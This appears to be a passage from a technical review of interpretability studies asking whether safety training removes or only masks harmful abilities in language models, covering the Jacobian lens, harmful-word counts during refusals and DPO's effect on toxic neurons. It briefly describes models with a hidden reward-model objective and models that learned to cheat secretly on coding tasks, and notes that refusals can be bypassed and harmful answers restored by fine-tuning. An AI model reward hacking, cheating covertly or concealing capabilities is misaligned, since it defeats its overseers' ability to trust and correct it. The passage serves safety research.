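J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's state at the same position or a later one. The ranking then comes from

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

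where W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalization step. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula gives the logit lens.

Because the average includes later positions, a word can rank high when the hidden state makes the model more likely to use it several tokens later. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, attributes most of the measured improvement over the logit lens to including these later positions. The lens therefore shows which words a state tends to promote across many contexts, including words the model never writes in the case at hand.

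Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on problems with a known intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. In all six sets of problems, it recovered the step more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens. The tuned lens often showed the final answer too early because it is trained to predict the model's output. If a model were about to refuse, the tuned lens would probably show mostly the refusal.

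The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that fit into a single token, and it lists words without showing how they relate. Its readings were mostly noise in the first third of the layers. According to the review, users should also expect missed concepts and false positives.

### Counting harmful words

The researchers collected 800 harmful prompts, 100 in each of eight categories such as privacy abuse, economic wrongdoing and deception. For each copy of the model, they then followed the same steps:

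1. The copy writes a reply to the prompt with greedy decoding.
2. The Jacobian lens reads the hidden states at the first token of the reply and at points 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. At each layer and point, the software keeps the 20 highest-ranked tokens.
3. A judge model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rates how concretely each token relates to the harm in the request, on a scale from 1 to 3.
4. In a second pass, the judge assigns the token one of six roles. Two of these are a harmful goal and a method that would help achieve it. The others include recognizing the danger and preventing it.

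The judge sees the prompt, its category and one token at a time. It doesn't know which copy, layer or reply the token came from. The count for one list of 20 is

C = sum_r 1[relevance_r = 3] · 1[role_r is a harmful goal or method]

where r runs from 1 to 20 and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Words of warning or caution don't add to the count, and the token ranked twentieth counts as much as the one ranked first.

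The main result is C averaged over the four points in the reply and over the layers between 45% and 90% of the way through the model. The researchers fixed this layer range after a pilot run but before seeing the remaining results.

### A difference of about one word in 200

At 4 billion parameters, the exposed copy averaged 0.11 more harmful words per list than the safety-only copy. This model has 72 lists of 20 tokens for each prompt, so the exposed copy had about eight extra harmful tokens among 1,440. Some of these are probably the same word at neighbouring layers. Averaged over the eight categories, the difference was 0.07 at each of the other two sizes.

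The difference was near zero at the first layer and larger in the middle and later ones. In the 4-billion-parameter model it peaked at 0.255 near the midpoint, and in the other two it peaked closer to the output. The lens reads the earliest layers poorly, which may partly explain why no difference appeared there.

The exposed copy produced more harmful words in 21 of the 24 combinations of model size and category, but the pattern across categories was inconsistent. Violence had the largest difference of the eight categories at 4 billion parameters (0.193) but a slightly negative one at 0.5 billion (−0.025).

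Three training runs are few for an effect of this size. The researchers chose one run per size in advance for additional tests. At 0.5 billion parameters, that run had a difference of 0.111, while the average of all three was 0.072, so the other two averaged about 0.052. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the mean. Even if the other two runs were identical, the interval would stretch from about −0.01 to 0.16. By the same calculation, the interval at 7 billion parameters also includes zero. The runs seem more consistent at 4 billion, where the chosen run had a difference of 0.121 and the others averaged 0.099. The difference is in the same direction at all three sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the evidence for any single size is weak.

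### A model must represent what it refuses

Finding harmful words in a model's hidden states when it refuses is weak evidence that it is withholding an answer. Suppose two requests differ by one word, and a model answers the first and refuses the second. If that word did not affect the hidden states, the model would treat both requests identically. A model that refuses selectively therefore has to represent whatever makes a request harmful, whether or not it could carry out the request.

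Experiments with the lens support this. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept in a prompt was enough to bring it to the top of the lens's ranking on most trials. In another test, a user mentioned having taken a dangerous dose of a painkiller. In the tuned model, words like "unsafe" and "dangerous" ranked high before the message ended, while the base model's top words at the same position were ordinary ones like "pain" and "now". *Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes using the lens to compare how well models recognize danger, so it treats danger-related words as a sign that a safeguard is working.

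Yang and colleagues' published examples show how hard it is to tell recognition from intent. When the exposed 4-billion-parameter copy refused to help someone cheat in a maths test, "secret" appeared in 4 of the 72 lists, and the judge classed it as a method. When it refused to help with lying on a job application, "misleading" appeared in 4 lists, and the judge classed it as a harmful goal. Either word could equally describe what is wrong with the request.

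Neither word appeared in the prompt or the refusal, but both appeared in the harmful replies that the copy gave after retraining. The researchers chose these examples for the match after seeing the later replies, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often such matches occur, and a single word is much less than a working answer.

Comparing the two copies gives better evidence. Both refuse the same requests, so both must represent what the requests are about. If the exposed copy represents more harmful goals and methods, understanding the requests can't be the whole explanation.

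Better recognition of harmful requests could still explain part of the difference. After training on 1,000 harmful answers, a model may recognize these requests in finer detail, which would produce more specific words. Yang and colleagues assign roles to the words to separate recognition from harmful content, but the judge bases each role on the prompt and the word alone. If both copies favour "misleading" for the same prompt, the judge gives the word the same role in both, even if one copy's later layers use it to refuse and the other's would use it to answer.

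### Other possible causes

The exposed copy also received more training overall. Its harmful stage made 250 weight updates with batches of 4 examples, while the safety stage made only about 16 with batches of 64. The exposed copy therefore received roughly 17 times as many updates as the safety-only copy and was trained on every prompt twice.

Yang and colleagues report no control that separates the effect of harmful content from that of extra training. A third copy of the model could do this if it received 250 updates on harmless replies to the same prompts, followed by the standard safety training. If its lists also contained about 0.1 more harmful words, the harmful answers would not be the cause.

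The wording of the refusals could also affect what the lens finds. From a quarter of the way through a reply, the hidden states reflect what the copy has already written. If one copy names the subject of the request while refusing and the other writes only that it can't help, the lens will probably find more subject-related words in the first copy's hidden states. Identical safety training should make the refusals similar, but the researchers measured each copy on its own text. Feeding both copies the same refusal would remove the effect of different wording.

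Word counts from each copy's refusals would also be a useful baseline. In a comment on the review, a reader describes using the Jacobian lens to detect hidden behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B. The lens scored 0.746 and a word-frequency method scored 0.690, a gap smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

Errors by the judge model could also produce a difference. Within a training run, the same word for the same prompt gets the same label in both copies, so errors matter only where the lists contain different words. If the exposed copy had one more recognition word per list, and the judge mislabeled a tenth of recognition words as harmful methods, those errors alone would create a difference of 0.1.

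Two human annotators checked part of the judge's work. The first rated 700 prompt-word pairs, and the second rated 100 of the same pairs. Their ratings agreed 94% of the time under a rule that tolerated some differences. The first annotator also confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms that the judge had given the highest relevance score.

This is good evidence that the judge can recognize a hazardous word. It doesn't validate the roles, because the annotators rated only whether a word named a concrete harm and were told to disregard any harmful meaning that came from the prompt. The distinction between a harmful method and a word that only identifies the danger therefore depends entirely on the judge model.

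### The size of the difference depends on the lens

Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement with other ways of reading the same hidden states, using one training run per size. The table gives the number of harmful words per list in the exposed copy minus the number in the safety-only copy.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 4 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens fitted to each copy | +0.111 | +0.121 | +0.100 |
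| Logit lens | −0.006 | +0.052 | +0.035 |
| Jacobian lens fitted to the original model | +0.136 | +0.302 | +0.242 |
| Jacobian lens fitted to each copy, top 10 tokens only | +0.063 | +0.072 | +0.057 |

The plain logit lens showed almost no difference at 0.5 billion parameters and less than half the difference at the other two sizes. This doesn't refute the main result, since the logit lens misses concepts in the middle layers that the Jacobian lens can detect. Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a model with a hidden objective of scoring well with the reward models used in its training. On ordinary prompts, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the Jacobian lens but not the logit lens.

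When each copy has its own Jacobian, a difference between the lists might come from the lenses rather than the hidden states. The third row removes that possibility by using one lens for both copies, and the difference is larger. The exact figure is not reliable, however, because the same hidden states at 4 billion parameters give 0.052, 0.121 or 0.302 depending on the method.

The figures may be larger because safety training changed the later layers to produce fewer harmful words from the same hidden state. The original model's lens doesn't include that change. If this is right, the lens finds some content that the original model would have put into words but the tuned copies would not. The ablation can't confirm this, because a lens fitted to a different model may misread the states.

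Other choices mattered less. Fitting the lens on three different sets of ordinary text changed the result at 4 billion parameters by no more than 0.004. Keeping only the top 10 tokens roughly halved the difference, so the extra harmful words aren't concentrated at the bottom of the lists.

It is less clear how well the lens works in models this small. Gurnee and colleagues developed it mainly on large commercial models and leave open how it behaves in smaller ones. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a blog post by a self-described beginner, found that it predicted the next few tokens worse than the logit lens did in two models with up to 355 million parameters. However, the Jacobian lens is meant to reveal intermediate concepts, which that test did not measure.

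### How much could the safety training erase?

The safety training was a single pass over 1,000 examples and made only 16 updates, compared with 250 in the earlier harmful stage. With the optimizers usually used for this kind of training, one update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. The learning rate was 0.00001 in both stages, so the harmful stage could move a weight by about 0.0025 and the safety stage by only about 0.00016. The safety updates were enough to make the model refuse nearly everything, which fits the finding that a small change to the opening of a reply can produce a refusal. But they had little chance of undoing the changes from the harmful stage.

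Commercial developers use far more data and usually add more training stages. Qwen1.5 is also more than two years old. Repeating the experiment with 10 or 100 times as much safety training would show whether the difference between the copies shrinks towards zero or levels off.

The study also compares only the finished copies, which makes it impossible to tell how much of the harmful training survived. Let C be the average number of harmful words per list. The surviving share would be

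S = (C_exposed, after safety training − C_safety-only) / (C_exposed, before safety training − C_original)

A remaining difference of 0.1 would be half of the increase if the harmful stage had raised the count by 0.2, but only 5% of it if that stage had raised the count by 2. In the second case, safety training would have removed nearly all of what the lens can detect.

Gurnee and colleagues followed a model through successive stages of training, but they studied cheating rather than dangerous knowledge. Other researchers had fine-tuned the model on documents about cheating on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning, during which it learned to cheat, and finally gave it safety training. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were almost absent from the lens in a comparison model trained without the documents or reinforcement learning. They appeared often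 after training on the documents, became more common after reinforcement learning and declined only partly after safety training. The requests didn't mention deception, so the model could not have picked up these words by understanding what the user wanted. The safety-trained model also still misbehaved on some coding tasks.

Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the extra words in the exposed copy affect what it does. Gurnee and colleagues ran such a test on a model they had trained to reflect on ethical principles. The training lowered the model's dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. When they deleted the directions the lens associates with 176 words about ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22, while the same deletion left the untrained model at 0.25. Researchers could run an equivalent test on the exposed copy by deleting the directions for harmful goals and methods, sampling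 many replies, and checking whether harmful ones were rarer than after deleting random directions.

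## What preference training does to toxic neurons

If safety tuning removes a model's ability to produce some kind of text, the weights behind that ability should change. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, tested this in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 OpenAI model with 355 million parameters. They located weights that promote toxic words, then used DPO to train the model to avoid toxic text. The model became much less toxic, but those weights hardly changed. Lee and colleagues concluded that the training had bypassed the ability instead of removing it. Later work confirms that the changes are small and spread out, but disputes how they make the text less toxic.

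### Finding the vectors

Each of the model's 24 layers contains a feed-forward block with 4,096 neurons. A neuron has two vectors of weights. The key, k, determines how active the neuron is, and the value vector, v, is what it adds to the hidden state when active. For a hidden state x, the block's output is

MLP(x) = sum_i m_i · v_i, where m_i = σ(k_i · x)

The function σ, which is GELU in this model, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values just below zero. The keys and value vectors are the same for every prompt, but the activations m_i depend on the text.

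Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe to tell toxic from non-toxic comments, using the last layer's hidden states averaged over each comment. Their dataset had 561,808 labelled comments, and the probe was 94% accurate on the held-out tenth. The probe is a vector of 1,024 weights, so they could compare it with the model's 98,304 value vectors. They kept the 128 closest to it in direction.

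Multiplying a value vector by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with a hidden state, shows which words the vector promotes. If e_w is the unembedding vector of token w, adding m · v to the final hidden state multiplies that token's probability by exp(m · e_w · v), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. One vector in layer 12 promoted "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "nonsense". Others promoted swear words or sexual terms.

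The researchers then tested whether these directions affect the output. They ran the model on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector. The unmodified model's average score was 0.453. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer lowered it to 0.245, and subtracting a single value vector from layer 19 lowered it to 0.305. The directions clearly affect toxic wording, but the researchers chose how strongly to subtract each vector, so the test doesn't measure how much a neuron normally contributes.

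### Similar weights, lower activations

For DPO, Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. Each pair had a preferred continuation, which GPT-2 produced by greedy decoding, and a rejected one, which GPT-2 produced while a steering method pushed it towards toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs.

| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
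| Toxicity | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 21.7 | 23.34 |
| Word overlap with real Wikipedia continuations (F1) | 0.193 | 0.195 |

Toxicity fell by 54% with little damage to ordinary writing. Yet the weights, including the toxic neurons' keys and value vectors, all had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original versions, where 1 means the same direction. The average difference in norm was below 0.00001, except in the unembedding, where it was below 0.001. The toxic neurons' activations, however, fell on the same prompts.

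Suppose a toy neuron's value vector adds 1.5 to the score of token X for each unit of activation and nothing to the score of token Y. Without the neuron, X scores 1 and Y scores 2. Training doesn't change the neuron's key k or its value vector, but it changes the hidden state x that reaches the neuron, so k · x falls from 2 to 0.2.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| k · x | 2 | 0.2 |
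| Activation, GELU(k · x) | 1.95 | 0.12 |
| Score of X | 3.93 | 1.17 |
| Score of Y | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of X | 87% | 30% |

The change in the hidden state can come from many tiny changes in earlier layers. Suppose an earlier neuron is inactive, with an activation of −0.1, and training moves its value vector by 0.02 in the direction of the toy neuron's key. The earlier neuron now adds −0.1 × 0.02, or −0.002, along that key. If 900 neurons do the same, k · x falls by 1.8.

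Lee and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2. In the layers before a toxic neuron, most value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the hidden state. Because most of those neurons had slightly negative activations, the changes to their value vectors pushed the hidden state away from the region that activates the toxic neuron. They call the total shift an offset. They suggest that the KL penalty in preference training keeps the offset spread across many small changes, since a large change to any one part would disturb the model's other behaviour, but they didn't test this by varying the penalty.

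The similarity of the weights is, on its own, weak evidence that the ability survived. As in *DANGERLENS*, the learning rate and the number of updates limited how far any weight could move, here to about 0.0015, whether or not it promoted toxic words. Lee and colleagues provide better evidence by reversing the effect, which brought toxicity back to its original level.

### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

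Lee and colleagues showed that toxic neurons became less active, but not how much of the drop in toxicity this caused. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (not the *DANGERLENS* team) estimated the share in two 2024 workshop papers. *Beyond Toxic Neurons* put it at only 4.9%, while *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* put it at 31.8%. They got both figures by projecting changes in the neurons' activity onto a toxicity probe.

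The expanded version, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), has Lee as a co-author and covers GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Its headline estimate uses activation patching instead. The researchers took each model as it was before DPO and set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO. If T is the toxicity score, those neurons explain a share of

(T_before − T_patched) / (T_before − T_DPO)

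In GPT-2, patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the probe lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. The patch therefore accounted for 0.080/0.335, or 23.9%, of DPO's reduction. These scores differ from the earlier ones because they come from a different toxicity detector. In the other models, patching the same number of neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 16.5% of the reduction. A narrower set, containing only neurons whose value vectors promote recognizably toxic words, accounted for 19.7% in GPT-2 and less than 2% in the other models.

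A fixed count of 256 neurons puts the larger models at a disadvantage because it covers about 0.06% of Llama's feed-forward neurons, compared with 0.26% of GPT-2's. Both shares are above the "fewer than 0.05%" that the paper mentions. Another of the paper's tests reduces this problem by patching far more neurons.

That test sorts neurons by the sign of their activation and the sign of their value vector's alignment with the probe. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is the product of these two values, so it can fall in four ways. In these made-up examples, each contribution falls by 0.05.

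| Alignment with the probe | Activation | Contribution to toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 → 0.9 | 0.5 → 0.45 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 → −0.15 | −0.025 → −0.075 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.1 | −0.5 → −0.55 |
| −0.5 | −0.15 → −0.05 | 0.075 → 0.025 |

Only the first row matches the mechanism Lee and colleagues described, in which an active toxic neuron becomes less active. Yang and colleagues patched the neurons in that row first, then added the other groups one at a time. Their toxicity scores imply the following shares of DPO's effect.

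| Neurons patched | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most aligned with the probe | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| All active toxic neurons whose contribution fell | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Plus anti-toxic neurons with negative activations | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Plus toxic neurons with negative activations | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| Plus active anti-toxic neurons | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

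The original explanation fits GPT-2 best, where active toxic neurons account for 41% of the reduction. In Llama, about 61,000 such neurons account for only 3%, so the limit of 256 neurons doesn't explain Llama's small share.

The shares are approximate because patching with an average discards variation between tokens, and the contributions don't simply add up. In Mistral, the top 256 neurons had a larger effect than a group of about 71,000. The paper also reports Mistral's toxicity after DPO as both 0.191 and 0.221, and using the second figure would raise the share for the top 256 from 16.5% to 18.2%.

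Any neuron whose contribution falls must belong to one of the four groups, whatever caused the fall, so the groups are less of a discovery than they may seem. They include 52% to 58% of all feed-forward neurons and leave out every neuron whose contribution rose, which helps explain how patching them can beat DPO. It is more informative that the training was so untargeted. The correlation between a neuron's alignment with the probe and its change in activation was at most 0.004 in all four models, and DPO increased the toxic contribution of nearly half the neurons.

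Small shifts across many neurons can still reduce toxicity as much as DPO does. When Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1%, each in the direction that reduces toxicity, the models were no more toxic than after DPO, even though their weights had not changed. However, F1 scores fell, from 0.225 to 0.196 in Llama. The result does not show that DPO's own shift works in exactly this way.

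*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) also suggests that toxicity isn't confined to a few vectors. It found that after toxic vectors are deleted, combinations of non-toxic ones can rebuild them. For example, if a deleted vector equals the sum of two others, the model can still produce it by activating both. To remove toxicity, a developer would have to find the whole set of directions involved.

Yang and colleagues infer that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities and that a small disturbance anywhere in the model might expose them. Their experiments support the claim about masking better than the claim about small disturbances. A change spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons could also be robust, since damage to any one part would leave most of the change in place.

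### From toxic wording to refusals

Avoiding toxic words is different from withholding an answer. Given the prompt "Holy", the original GPT-2 continued with a swear word, while the DPO version continued with "cow". The second continuation is more polite but means much the same, so the tuned model withheld no information. A swear word is also easy to find with the logit lens because it is often a single token. The answer to a refused question consists mostly of ordinary words in a particular order, so no single value vector is likely to reveal it.

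The training data also favoured the result. Lee and colleagues used their toxicity probe both to find the toxic vectors and to steer GPT-2 when generating the rejected continuations. DPO therefore trained the model against text made with the same direction they later used to analyse the model. Yang and colleagues built their pairs the same way. Ordinary safety data is not tied to a single direction in this way.

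Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied broader safety training in 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma families. After supervised fine-tuning, they applied DPO with a method that rescales activations without changing the original weights. They then ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and copied the activations of the top 20,000 neurons from the DPO model into the supervised one at every token.

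These neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, restored most of DPO's safety improvement, while random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The paper reports a recovery of over 90%. From its benchmark scores, the recovered share of DPO's improvement over the supervised model works out to 102% for Llama, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma on BeaverTails, and 71% to 82% on HarmBench.

The value vectors of the top neurons promoted food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, none of them recognizably about safety. So the vocabulary method that worked for swear words fails here. The study also can't show whether normal training would preserve the vectors, because its training method couldn't change them.

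Refusals also seem to depend heavily on the feed-forward layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) built hybrids of aligned and unaligned models. Hybrids that took their feed-forward weights from the aligned model recovered at least 2.7 times as much refusal behaviour as those that took only its attention weights. Adding more aligned blocks sometimes reduced refusals, which also suggests that contributions are not additive. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), disabling 0.1% of feed-forward neurons cut refusal rates by more than half. Refusals may therefore depend on fewer neurons than reduced toxicity does, although the studies choose and test their neurons differently.

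An offset may even suit refusals better than toxicity. Leaving out the normalization step, a hidden state h gives two candidate tokens, a and b, the log odds

log p(a) − log p(b) = (w_a − w_b) · h

where w_a and w_b are the tokens' unembedding vectors. The quickest way to favour a is to move h along w_a − w_b. If training always prefers "I" to "Here" at the start of a reply, that direction is the same for every harmful prompt. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses similar reasoning to treat DPO as adding roughly one fixed vector to the hidden state. It notes that the formula is exact only where the two replies first differ, and that different token pairs needn't share a direction. A standard refusal opening meets the condition much better than a varied collection of insults.

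Factual knowledge may be more stable than refusals under this kind of training. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites work by Du and colleagues in which directions for refusal shifted substantially after pretraining, while those for truthfulness did not. This is consistent with tuning that affects a model's willingness to answer more than its knowledge. It doesn't show that particular facts are preserved, though, because a truthfulness direction only separates true statements from false ones.

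The most direct recent evidence about weights complicates the idea of a thin mask. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, scored individual weights in tuned Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. With L as the model's loss on a harmful reply, the score of a weight W is

I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful reply less likely. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −3, for example, scores −0.6, so deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.6. The researchers deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for harmless tasks.

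Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers even with refusals bypassed. Most general abilities survived, with the largest loss in following instructions. Deleting weights chosen using one type of harm also reduced harmful answers of other types. The same method failed to separate factual knowledge from the model's other abilities.

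This separation appeared mainly in safety-tuned models. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, deleting such weights after pretraining or supervised fine-tuning had little effect once refusals were bypassed, but deleting them from the DPO stage onwards impaired the harmful answers themselves. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training changes how a model produces harmful text as well as teaching it to refuse. They acknowledge that any additional training could contribute, but an instruction-tuned Mistral model without explicit safety training showed no such separation.

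Reorganization is still different from removal. After the deletions, the models could recognize harmful requests and explain their risks, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored harmful answers, though some had the right structure but no usable substance. A model can also reorganize while its weights stay nearly unchanged. In the toxicity study, Mistral's value vectors before and after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99, but its activations shifted by an average of 16.7%.
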